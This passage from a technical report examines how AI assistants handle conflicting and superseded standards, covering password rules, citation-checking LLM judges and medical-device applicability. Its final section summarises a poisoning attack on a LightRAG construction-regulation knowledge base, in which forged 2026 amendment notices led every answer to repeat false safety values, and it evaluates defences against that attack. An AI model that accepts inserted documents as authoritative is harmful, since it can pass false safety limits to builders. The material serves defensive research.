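The two documents also apply to different organisations. NIST writes its guidelines for US federal information systems, but they apply to national security systems only if the responsible officials approve. Other organisations may use them voluntarily. PCI DSS is for organisations that handle card data or can affect its security, but the card brands and acquirers decide who has to comply. A federal agency that takes card payments, such as for park entrance fees, may have to follow both.

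Even then, the agency can often satisfy both. According to PCI SSC's FAQ 1590, the 90-day rule in requirement 8.3.9 doesn't apply where users log in with multi-factor authentication, meaning a password plus something else, such as a security key.

| Organisation and login | PCI DSS 8.3.9 | SP 800-63B-4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop, password only | 90-day changes or continuous analysis | Voluntary | Either option is allowed |
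| Online shop, multi-factor | Doesn't apply | Voluntary | No scheduled changes needed |
| Federal agency without card data | Doesn't apply | No scheduled changes | No scheduled changes |
| Federal agency with card data, password only | 90-day changes or continuous analysis | No scheduled changes | Continuous analysis, or add a second factor |

The first and last rows cover few systems. Another PCI SSC FAQ lists two situations in which a password alone is still enough. One is a login to a system outside the protected card-data environment that is connected to it or affects its security, provided the user can't get into the environment from that system. The other is a further login inside the environment, after the user has entered it with multi-factor authentication.

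Multi-factor authentication resolves the conflict over scheduled password changes, but not the one over which characters passwords must contain. PCI DSS requires both letters and digits, even when users also need a second factor, while NIST forbids such composition rules. An assistant that recommended multi-factor authentication as the whole solution would miss this second conflict. An agency bound by both standards could replace passwords with, for example, smart cards and fingerprints, or it could document a compensating control, which is an alternative measure that achieves the purpose of a PCI DSS requirement.

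PCI SSC's *Can organizations use alternative password management methods* also addresses the conflict directly. It warns against adopting single recommendations from NIST's guidelines in isolation, and argues that an organisation that drops scheduled password changes without adding other controls meets the intent of neither document. The council's view is authoritative for PCI DSS, but on NIST's guidelines it is only another body's opinion. The page is undated and doesn't identify the NIST edition it discusses, so an assistant should attribute the opinion to the council, not to NIST.

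If the manager of an online shop asks whether staff must change their passwords every 90 days, a good answer might be:

> Requirement 8.3.9 of PCI DSS 4.0.1 applies only where staff log in to a covered system with just a password, not where they use multi-factor authentication. It calls for either a password change every 90 days or continuous, automated analysis of account security. NIST's SP 800-63B-4 forbids scheduled changes, but it is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or law makes it binding. Your acquirer or card brand can tell you whether you have to comply with PCI DSS.

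A shorter answer could quote PCI DSS accurately and still mislead the manager. The standard does say "changed at least once every 90 days", but the next word is "OR", so changing the password is only one of the options. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Position* that an answer about health can be literally faithful to its sources and still mislead a patient.

### Combining old and new cryptography

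Post-quantum cryptography covers encryption and digital signatures designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST standardised three such algorithms in 2024. Some agencies want organisations to combine a new algorithm with an older one in a "hybrid", so that an attacker has to break both.

*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) reports that the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, have set hybrid requirements instead of simply adopting the new standards. One reason for hybrids is that two of the three algorithms depend on the same family of mathematical problems, so a single discovery could weaken both. NIST allows hybrids but doesn't require them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for US national security systems, said in its 2024 guidance that it had confidence in the new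 algorithms and wouldn't require hybrids.

All four agencies know that the new algorithms could have undiscovered flaws. They differ on whether protection against those flaws is worth the extra complexity, which can itself introduce errors. A supplier to both the German government and the US military may need two configurations, and an assistant can't choose between them without knowing which customer the configuration is for.

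### Rules for choosing between two documents

Lawyers have long used three rules for conflicting texts: a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a specific rule over a general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. Engineers often add a fourth, that the strictest requirement prevails. The rules give different results when a shop that accepts payment cards decides whether to require scheduled password changes.

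| Rule | Document it selects |
|---|---|
| Higher authority | NIST's by government rank, PCI DSS by power over this shop |
| Specific over general | PCI DSS, because it is specifically for payment systems |
| Later over earlier | NIST's, because it came out 13 months later |
| Strictest requirement | Neither |

The second and third rules contradict each other here. "Later over earlier" is the weaker one because it makes sense mainly for documents from the same authority. NIST can't repeal a payment-industry rule by publishing something newer. The first rule is ambiguous until it is clear who is asking. A language model that scores sources on general authority, as in ConflictRAG, may well rank the government document higher even though it doesn't bind the shop.

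"Strictest" has an exact meaning only in some cases. Let A be the set of all designs that comply with one document, and B the set that comply with the other. The first document is stricter if every design that complies with it also complies with the second, but not the other way round:

$$A\subsetneq B$$

Following the stricter requirement works for password length. For accounts that need only a password, NIST requires at least 15 characters and PCI DSS normally requires 12, so a 15-character minimum satisfies both. With multi-factor authentication, NIST's minimum drops to 8 while PCI DSS's stays at 12, so PCI DSS becomes stricter.

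For scheduled changes on password-only accounts, the sets are:

- A (NIST): every policy without scheduled changes
- B (PCI DSS): every policy with changes at least every 90 days, and every policy with continuous analysis
- A ∩ B: every policy with continuous analysis and no scheduled changes

Neither document is stricter, because each allows some policies that the other forbids. Some policies satisfy both, but a search for the strictest rule would miss them. If no policy satisfied both, the organisation would need an exemption or a decision from whoever enforces the documents.

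Some documents also state how they rank against other documents, which is safer than letting a model infer it. Under PCI DSS, national, state or local law prevails over the standard. The council's information supplements "do not supersede, replace, or extend" the standard. *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) lists a supplement on compensating controls that came out in June 2026, two years after the standard. An assistant that prefers the newest text would rank this supplement above the standard, although it can't change any of the standard's requirements.

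Before applying these rules, the assistant should check whether each document binds the user, then whether both cover the case on the relevant date, and then whether the user can comply with both. These simpler checks are enough for most of the organisations in the password example. Bacellar's formal treatment of replacement doesn't cover the remaining cases, because it assumes a single relation that every authority accepts.

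### An assistant that judges whether a standard applies

Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning*, tried to automate the first check for medical devices in China and the United States. Their knowledge base has more than 3,900 entries on standards and regulations, each with its region, scope and status. The system works in four steps:

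1. The user describes a device in ordinary language.
2. An embedding search finds the five standards whose descriptions are most similar.
3. A GPT model labels each standard as mandatory, recommended or not applicable, with a reason and, where possible, a clause.
4. The program groups the labels by country and flags differences, for example when a standard is mandatory in China and has no counterpart in the US results.

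Experts prepared answers for 105 real devices. The table compares the system with three simpler methods.

| Method | A correct standard among the first five | Correct applicability labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87% | 71% |
| Embedding search only | 69% | 31% |
| Word overlap | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 without search | 18% | 14% |

The paper's summary reports 73% classification accuracy, but that is the share of devices for which the system got at least one standard right. The 87% figure for the search is also based on a lenient measure, because a device may need many standards and the search had to find only one. A manufacturer that tests for one mandatory standard and misses four others still can't sell the device.

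The scoring also ignores editions. The program removes the year from each standard's number before comparing answers, so "YY 0667-2008" becomes "yy0667" and a withdrawn edition would count as correct. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may contain superseded standards. They also mention a fallback during evaluation that takes labels from the answer key for "consistency tests", but they don't make clear whether this affected the published scores.

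A more basic weakness of the labelling method is that its prompt instructs the model to treat words such as "shall" as signs that a standard is mandatory. "Shall" marks what someone must do to comply with a document, not whether anyone has to comply with it. For example, SP 800-63B-4 uses the word throughout but is voluntary for private companies.

The same problem may have affected the paper's main example, a vacuum tube for collecting blood. The system labelled three Chinese standards as mandatory, but two have numbers that begin "YY/T", where the T means "recommended". For the United States, it retrieved a regulation on glucose tests and a standard on glucose meters, but no requirement for the tube itself. It missed 21 CFR 862.1675, a regulation on blood collection devices that names vacuum sample tubes and puts them in Class II. Han and colleagues conclude that such tubes probably face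 light regulation in the United States, which suggests a lower-risk class than Class II. An assistant should therefore never report that no requirement exists just because its search found none.

Many other errors came from vague input. Descriptions such as "monitoring device" shared too little wording with the relevant standards for the search to find them. Broad scopes such as "general performance requirements" often led the model to label a standard as recommended when it wasn't directly relevant. Asking the user what the device does would probably have prevented some of these errors. Licensing kept ISO and IEC standards out of the collection, although they are the obvious basis for comparing countries. Han and colleagues measured retrieval and labelling but not whether the flagged differences between countries were real, so the blood tube example is the only detailed evidence on that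 question.

### Different conflicts need different answers

An assistant that finds a disagreement has to decide how to present it. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that this depends on the type of conflict. They collected 458 general questions, searched the web, and kept an average of 9.2 results per question. Two annotators independently classified each set of results and resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome.

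A language model then judged whether each answer had the right form for its type of conflict. It agreed with people on 89 of 100 answers. The percentages below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. In the "classify first" condition, Gemini named the type of conflict before answering. In the last column, the researchers gave it the correct type.

| Type | Questions | Right form of answer | Plain prompt | Classify first | Type given |
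|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Direct, without hedging | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the answers without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarises the views neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Gives the current, reliable answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

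Across the six model configurations tested, plain prompts produced answers in the right form 59.4% to 68.3% of the time. When there was a right fact to give, 87% to 92% of answers contained it, so the problem was mostly presentation. When the models were given the correct type, they used the right form 87.6% to 90.6% of the time, but even the best model identified the type correctly only 65.3% of the time on its own. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may classify better.

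For standards, the difference between complementary information and conflicting opinions matters most. Cattan and colleagues call answers complementary if one person could accept all of them at once. Two countries' limits for the same heater are complementary because each is correct in its own country. Presenting them as a dispute would wrongly suggest that the user may choose between them. The password rules are complementary for a shop bound only by PCI DSS, but they conflict for a federal agency that has to follow both. The same two passages can therefore require different answers for different users, and a classifier given only the passages can't determine which answer is needed.

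### Conflicts settled without telling the user

The low score for conflicting opinions is partly due to answers that hide a disagreement. In a sample of failures that Cattan and colleagues examined, the model gave either one view or several with a strong bias towards one. A user who reads such an answer has no reason to look for other views.

A higher figure comes from medicine, where RAG systems reportedly settle conflicts silently in about three of four queries. The figure traces back to *HealthContradict* (2026), a test set of 920 health questions, each with two documents that take opposite positions. Each question has an answer that scientific evidence supports, so a model that silently ignores the wrong document does roughly what Cattan and colleagues recommend for misinformation. The figure is a poor estimate of how often an assistant for standards would wrongly hide a disagreement,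 because two standards can both be right.

An assistant's silence about a conflict between standards is more worrying if it chooses between them arbitrarily. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models the same correct and contradictory documents in opposite orders. An operator could test for this by giving an assistant the NIST and PCI DSS passages in both orders. If the recommendation changes, the assistant is choosing by position rather than by which document binds the user.

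### Answering, reporting the disagreement or asking first

A user with a heater to test or a login page to build needs to know what to do. If only one document binds that user, the assistant should give a single answer and name the document and its scope, so that the user can spot a wrong assumption. It should mention the other document only if the user is likely to come across it and be confused. Many people have heard that NIST opposes scheduled password changes, so the shop's answer should mention that, but it needn't mention a third rule from some other country.

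Reporting too many disagreements has a cost. In Cattan and colleagues' test, classifying first raised the success rate on conflicting opinions by 37.1 percentage points but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions with no conflict. Suppose an assistant receives only these two types of question, and a share x involve real disagreement. Classifying first then helps overall only if

$$0.371\,x>0.037\,(1-x)$$

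This holds when x is above about 9%. If disagreements are rarer than that, the extra hedging spoils more answers than it improves. The threshold is rough because the loss amounts to only six questions, and it weights all mistakes equally. Hiding a conflict over a safety limit is much worse than adding an unnecessary caveat, so an operator may accept many caveats to avoid one such failure. But users may stop reading warnings that appear under every answer.

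Asking a question first avoids the caveats but takes the user's time. If the assistant's best guess about the missing fact is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs L and a question costs c, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

For example, if 95% of a company's heaters go to Germany, an assistant that assumes a heater is going there will be wrong one time in twenty. It should ask for the country if a wrong answer would do more than twenty times as much harm as the interruption. That is easily true of an electrical safety limit that goes into production, but perhaps not of a trainee's background question. Stating the assumption in the answer reduces the expected harm, because the user may notice that the assumption is wrong.

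When there are only two or three possibilities, the assistant can often give all of them, as in the shop's answer about password-only and multi-factor logins. This takes a sentence or two and works even if the user doesn't know which case applies. With twenty countries, it is better to ask. The most useful question depends on what separates the documents:

- **Place**, if national versions or conditions differ.
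- **Date**, if the answer depends on when someone sold, installed or applied for approval of something.
- **Contract**, if the documents are voluntary until a customer, bank or agency requires them. A contract can also name an old edition, which the supplier may then have to follow even after a new one comes out.

Cattan and colleagues left clarifying questions out of their test and looked for one combined answer to each query, so their scores don't measure how much a well-chosen question would help. This is a limitation for standards, where the user could often supply the missing fact in a word.

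Two binding documents can conflict even when the user has supplied every fact. The assistant should quote both requirements, suggest any design that satisfies both, and name whoever can grant an exception. For PCI DSS, it should refer the user to the acquirer or card brand. If the assistant just picked one document, the user would unknowingly breach the other.

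## Checking whether a cited document is still in force

Date filters control which chunks reach the language model, but the model may still cite an old edition from its training data. A program can catch this by checking the citations in the finished answer before the user receives it.

### Looking up the citation

Suppose an answer about the invented heater standard reads "The limit is 0.9 mA (H:2018, clause 8)". The simplest check has three steps:

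1. The program extracts the cited document, H:2018, and the date the question concerns.
2. It finds H:2018 in the amendment record, which lists H:2025 as its replacement from 1 July 2026.
3. It flags the answer if the question concerns that date or a later one.

Prior and colleagues extracted the dates from their German legal questions with a fixed text pattern, which is enough when the question states a date. Otherwise the program has to use the date the assistant assumed. The program also can't check an answer that cites "H" without an edition, so the prompt should tell the model to name the edition.

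Looking up a cited document in the amendment record takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can't flag a replacement that is missing from the record. The alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the answer and the documents and reports any problems.

| Situation | Lookup | Judge that reads the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The answer cites a replaced document, and the record lists the replacement | Flags it | Usually flags it |
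| The answer cites a replaced document, but the record lacks the replacement | Passes it | May flag it, if it has the newer document |
| The answer cites the new edition but gives the old limit | Passes it | May flag it |
| The record wrongly lists a replacement | Raises a false alarm | May notice that the documents don't fit |

The judge needs the newer document because its memory is unreliable. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whether a given version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 answered 66.9% of these yes-or-no questions correctly without its reasoning mode and 90.8% with it. When asked to name the version in force, it was right only about 60% of the time in either mode.

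### Telling a real check from suspicion of old documents

Developers can also combine the two methods by showing the judge what the amendment record lists for the cited document. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when that record has gaps. They took 48 replacements from the RFC index and paired each with four answers, only one of which was wrong. One of the replacements was in August 2011, when RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, on IPv6 in mobile networks.

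| Answer | What it cites | Date in the question | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 | October 2026 | No |
| Control | RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Yes |
| Date control | RFC 6312 | Before RFC 6342 came out | Yes |
| Decoy | An older RFC from another pair, which a newer RFC updates but doesn't replace | After the update | Yes |

A judge that flags anything old will catch the fault but also flag the date control. One that flags a document whenever a newer one on the same subject exists will flag the decoy. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to 5.

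In the main test, four other judges each received the question, the answer, and the title, date and abstract of both RFCs. Shah and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned the replacement from the abstracts, so the judges had to infer that one RFC had replaced the other.

For each problem, the judge had to name a document and choose a reason, such as "superseded", "not yet published" or "content error", from a list. A fault counted as caught only if the judge named the cited RFC and gave "superseded" as the reason. Without this rule, a judge could get credit for an irrelevant complaint. In the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to all 24 faults when it saw only the citation, but gave the right reason for 11.

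The reasons for an objection matter even more when the answer is correct. With both abstracts and no record, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 correct answers used as controls, but none of its objections concerned whether the RFC was in force. Shah and colleagues suspect that Gemini objected because the question contains the old RFC's title while the answer cites a different number. Counting these objections as false alarms would have made Gemini look wrong about whether the RFC was in force in nearly half of the controls.

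### Gaps in the record

When given a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each caught all 48 faults, and the small open model Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A lookup in the same record would also have caught all 48, so this result is weak evidence of how capable the models are as judges.

Shah and colleagues then removed 24 of the 48 replacements from the record at random, so that it listed the old RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught from the abstracts alone, and how many it caught when it also saw the record's entry, presented in four ways.

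| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as unverified | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini missed one fault with no record and 23 with the incomplete one, although the abstracts contained the same evidence in both conditions. The judges passed nearly all the missed answers without objection, so a user would have had no hint of a conflict.

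The drop also appeared in a second random sample of 24 replacements, 12 of which were also in the first. Across the 36 distinct replacements, the catch rate fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 each for GPT-5.5 and Gemma, and 31 for Claude. Giving a judge the record never led it to catch a fault it had otherwise missed. The differences between judges are less certain. In the pilot, which removed other replacements, Claude lost only one of its 11 catches.

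Changing the record's entries from "in force" to "no replacement recorded" barely helped, although the new wording was true. So a developer can't fix the problem just by wording the entries more carefully.

Labelling the entry as an unverified note from an automated tool worked much better for three of the judges, as did warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The improvements for Gemini and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Claude also recovered its earlier score, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for a significant result after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most five of the 13 catches it had lost.

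However, the false alarms came back with the catches. These are the decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly reported as no longer valid:

| Judge | No record | "In force" | Labelled as unverified | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to have responded to the warning by switching from following the record to following the abstracts. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the abstracts case by case would have had little reason to flag more decoys after the warning.

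### Why the judges may follow the record

The judges had reason to trust the record. Under the plain "in force" wording, nothing in the prompt suggested that the record was incomplete, and following it prevented most false alarms on decoys. But the judges had no way to report a conflict, so Shah and colleagues later added "record conflict" to the list of reasons. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts that it did not flag in the main test. An operator could send such reports to a person, though this result comes from a single exploratory run.

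Language models that review code show a similar weakness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, with notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, and others that one was missing. Compared with true notes, the false reassurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because a model told that a check is missing tends to look for it and find it. An "in force" entry is also a reassurance, and may lead a judge to stop looking.

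A warning doesn't always help. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score the same 20 texts with and without seeing a low score from a supposed earlier attempt. Seven gave lower scores on average when they saw the low score, and telling a judge to disregard it didn't reduce the effect. Shah and colleagues' warning may have worked better because it named a specific defect and the judge could check the abstracts. These mixed results are a good reason to test any warning on the judge that will receive it.

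### How much the judges relied on similar titles

The high scores without a record may partly reflect how RFCs are titled. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new titles are nearly identical. Gemma caught 29 of those 33 faults but only 2 of the 15 with different titles. Claude caught 30 of the 33 and 7 of the 15, Gemini 32 and 11, and GPT-5.5 33 and 13. Every decoy that a judge flagged also had nearly the same title as its update.

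Similar titles are often good evidence that one RFC has replaced another, but they are weaker evidence for other standards. A revised standard may keep its title, but a replacement may also have a different one, as when a standard for all heating appliances replaces one for portable heaters. An amendment may have the same title as the standard it amends without replacing it.

The test also gave the judges the newer document. When the record lacks a replacement, a deployed assistant has to search for the newer one, and Bacellar's lodash example shows that it can be far down the results. The catch rates without a record are therefore probably higher than an operator would get. The test covers only whole replacements, and the judges saw only abstracts. Recent replacements are also more likely to be missing from real records.

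### Running the lookup and the judge separately

A judge that relies on the record adds little to a lookup. When the record is missing half the replacements, a lookup catches 24 of the 48 faults. Given the same record, Gemini caught 25, Gemma 23, and GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each. All four judges would have caught more faults without the record.

The obvious alternative is to keep the two checks apart. The program looks up the citation, the judge reads the documents without seeing the record, and either can flag the answer. Shah and colleagues didn't run this design, but their figures are enough to calculate its result. The lookup catches the 24 faults still in the record. For the other 24, the judge's catches without a record apply:

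- Gemini: 24 + 23 = 47
- GPT-5.5: 24 + 23 = 47
- Claude: 24 + 17 = 41
- Gemma: 24 + 13 = 37

All the false alarms here come from the judge. The lookup raises none because the record omits some replacements but lists no wrong ones. Without a record, GPT-5.5 flagged 9 of 144 correct answers (8 decoys, 1 control and no date controls). The table compares this design with two in which the judge sees the record.

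| Judge | Faults caught, judge sees the record | Faults caught, record with a warning | Faults caught, separate checks | False alarms in the same three designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 46 | 47 | 0, 6, 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 | 47 | 0, 9, 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 | 41 | 4, 8, 12 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 29 | 37 | 0, 1, 6 |

For the three larger models, a warning did about as well as separate checks, and with Claude it raised fewer false alarms. Separate checks are still the safer default because they don't depend on how a model reacts to a warning. With separate checks, the operator also knows which one raised each flag. A flag from the lookup includes the replacement document's number, while a flag from the judge is a suspicion that somebody should investigate.

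Whether the judge is worth adding depends on how complete the record is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers cite a replaced document, and that 95 of the 950 correct answers cite a document that a newer one has updated but not replaced. At the rates in the test, Gemini would raise about 12 false alarms on those 95. If the record contains half the replacements, the lookup catches 25 of the 50 errors and Gemini catches about 24 more, which easily justifies the false alarms. If the record contains 90% of the replacements, the lookup catches 45 errors and Gemini catches about 5 more, so the reviewer gets about 12 false alarms for 5 additional errors caught. That may still be worthwhile when the answers concern electrical safety limits.

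An amendment record that distinguishes updates from replacements could remove many of these false alarms. The RFC index lists every decoy pair under "Updates". If a judge suspects that RFC 8210 has replaced RFC 6810, the program can find the pair there and drop the flag. The judge would have to name the suspected replacement, because a document updated by one RFC may have been replaced by another.

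Research on made-up references supports keeping the lookup's output away from the judge. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that detect false bibliography entries. When they put a lookup tool's output into GPT-5.1's prompt, the model detected 84.3% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 14.4% of the real ones. When the tool decided the clear cases itself and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1, the two together detected 97.4% and wrongly flagged 3.9%. They developed the tool alongside the test, so they treat the second result as an upper limit.

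In a version of that design for standards, a recorded replacement is a clear case, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the document is in force. If the program treated every document without a recorded replacement as current, the faults the judge is meant to catch would never reach the judge.

A separate step can also handle the judge's own suspicions. Liu and Gao had a model check each of the analyser's claims against the code in one call, then showed the refuted claims to the judge. When false reassurances were present, this raised one model's detection rate from 54% to 66%. Another model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been due to chance. An instruction to treat the reassurances as unverified initially raised detection by 18 points, but the gain on new functions was small and not significant.

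### The Indian rooftop-solar study

Shah and colleagues first developed their test on the Indian solar rules and the AI-extracted amendment record described earlier. Each case was an invented application for a rooftop installation, with an electricity bill, an installer's proposal and a record from the power company. Each answer approved or rejected the application and cited the clauses it relied on. The faulty answers cited a clause that had been replaced.

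The final set had 42 cases based on 14 replaced clauses, and seven models judged them. When shown both versions of the clause, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 34 of the 42 faults for the right reason and Qwen 2.5 14B caught 13. When Shah and colleagues removed half the links from the record, Qwen 14B caught 13 faults that the lookup missed, but missed 13 that the lookup caught. Claude caught 14 that the lookup missed, as well as every fault the lookup caught.

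They report these results only descriptively because the answer key failed its quality checks. They had planned to go ahead only if people accepted at least 95% of the key's answers, but people accepted 23 of the 40 they checked (57%). Most of the rejected answers were incomplete or cited the wrong clause. A person who applied the scoring rule to 50 replies agreed with the automatic scorer on 70%, also below the planned 95%.

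Claude objected to 37 of the 42 supposedly correct answers even when it saw the record, but some of those objections may have been right, so it is impossible to tell how many were false alarms. The two people who labelled the cases, neither a legal professional, chose exactly the same set of deciding clauses in only 15% of the cases they both labelled. The RFC test avoids this problem because it relies on the publisher's own index. A company testing a judge on its own standards should start with replacements the publisher has recorded, and add harder cases only after people have agreed on the answers.

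### When an agent can check only two sources

A lookup takes so little time that a program can run one on every citation. Reading the source documents takes longer, so an AI agent working from many stored notes may check only a few. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied which ones agents choose.

In the main experiment, the agent managed a business and inherited six one-line notes, each linked to the record it came from. According to one note, a targeted discount had driven customers away and should never be used again. In half the trials, a later record had withdrawn this ban, but the note still included it. The agent could check two notes, and each check returned the note's original record and any newer one. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting, and the agent had to decide what to do.

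Six models checked a note containing a ban in 20.1% of 900 trials. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral text, they checked the same note 66.9% of the time. The models apparently treated a firm ban as settled. Even when a later record had withdrawn the ban, they followed the old note in 116 of 150 trials (77.3%).

Nakayashiki then assigned one of the two checks to the outdated note. The share of decisions that matched the current record rose by 74.0 percentage points, from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150, so the agents could clearly use the newer record once they had it. In a later experiment, ten other models gained 62.0 points on average. These gains show how much the choice of which notes to check affects the results, but assigning the check this way isn't a usable method, because the experimenter knew which note was out of date.

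In another experiment, the agents checked the outdated note 17.0% of the time when allowed two checks and 88.7% when allowed four. Showing the date of the latest source record beside every note made no measurable difference. Three of the six notes had newer records, and the dates didn't show which change mattered.

A one-sentence instruction telling the agent to prefer notes that state a limit or prohibition on an action it was considering worked far better. With two checks, decisions that matched the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. This was easier than it would often be in practice, because only three notes contained a limit or prohibition and the outdated one applied to the tempting action. An agent that picked two of those three at random would have found the outdated note two times out of three.

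An assistant that answers from standards should look up every citation and save the slower checks for limits and prohibitions that affect what the user is about to do. If an answer cites ten clauses, the judge or a human reviewer should read the sources for a leakage limit before those for the definition of a heater.

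## Forged amendments and false updates

Looking up a citation works only if the amendment record is right. Some programs rely on the documents themselves to identify what they replace, so anyone who can add a file to the knowledge base could retire a valid requirement with a file that falsely claims to amend it. This could also happen by accident, for instance if someone uploads a rejected draft headed "Amendment 2".

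A preference for newer text makes the problem worse, because an invented date looks the same as a real one. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* includes a test of four language models, now old, on pairs of passages that people had rated equally relevant. Each model first picked one passage as more relevant. The researchers then dated that passage 1980 and the other 2025 and changed nothing else. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average.

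### Three amendments that never existed

In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested forged amendments to the UK's Approved Documents. LightRAG is an open-source RAG program that searches both text chunks and a graph of entities and their relations. A language model builds the graph during indexing. The main knowledge base had 850 chunks from the October 2024 Approved Documents and a government manual. The attacker could add documents but not change the model or the existing files.

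Three forged notices each announced a 2026 amendment that changed one value. The assistant answered the matching question three times with the main knowledge base and three times with a larger one that also contained genuine amendments.

| Requirement | Real value | Forged value | Automatic score for the six answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 6 partly correct |
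| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 correct, 2 partly correct |
| Guarding height at roof edges | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 correct |

All 18 answers repeated the forged value and presented the original requirement as superseded. A typical answer gave the stair width as 800 mm in the 2019 text, then added that a 2026 booklet had changed it to 900 mm. The scorer checked only whether the required values appeared, so it rated ten answers correct and eight partly correct. A builder who followed the answers on roof edges would put up guarding 100 mm too low.

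These three cases show that testing an assistant for standards requires checking which document and date it gives for a number, as well as whether the number is right. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and He doesn't present them as one.

The main experiment used more ordinary false passages and 150 questions, 93 of them about life safety. The hypotheses and their tests were fixed before the first attack. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value, omitted every required value and wasn't a refusal. With five false passages per question, the attack usually succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. An attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22, contrary to the registered prediction that it would do better. The forged amendments had a success rate of zero by this strict measure, because the answers still mentioned the real values.

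### Three defences in eight combinations

He tested three defences against the graph attack:

- **Provenance filter:** The program keeps a manifest, a list of approved documents with their hashes. It ranks chunks from these documents above chunks that it can't trace to the list.
- **Value table:** The program compares numerical relations in the graph with a table of official values and removes those that contradict it.
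- **Inference check:** A natural language inference model checks whether the cited text supports each sentence of the answer. If it can't confirm a sentence, the assistant withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

The filter scores each chunk as

$$\text{score}=\alpha s+\beta t-\gamma u$$

where s is similarity to the question, t is trust and u measures how unusual the chunk looks. A chunk from an approved document with a matching hash has t = 2, and an untraceable chunk has t = −1. All approved chunks have the same t, so the trust term doesn't change their order.

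Each combination answered 72 questions targeted by the attack and 78 others, three times each. The table gives the results.

| Defences | Attack success | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Value table | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
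| Inference check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Filter and value table | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and inference check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Value table and inference check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

The filter roughly doubled the share of correct answers to targeted questions, with no measurable loss on the others. In a separate test without any attack, its main configuration left accuracy unchanged, though the statistical margin allowed for a loss of up to 4.6 percentage points. A variant that searched the graph differently lost 32 points, so operators need to test the exact configuration before using it.

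The value table had no measurable effect. It covered only about half the questions, and the attack misstated where a requirement applied, which can't be checked against a table of numbers.

Adding the inference check to an otherwise undefended assistant lowered accuracy on the other questions by 74 points. In this batch, the check never found a contradiction and withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them. LightRAG cites whole files, so the model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A check against the exact passage might withhold far fewer answers.

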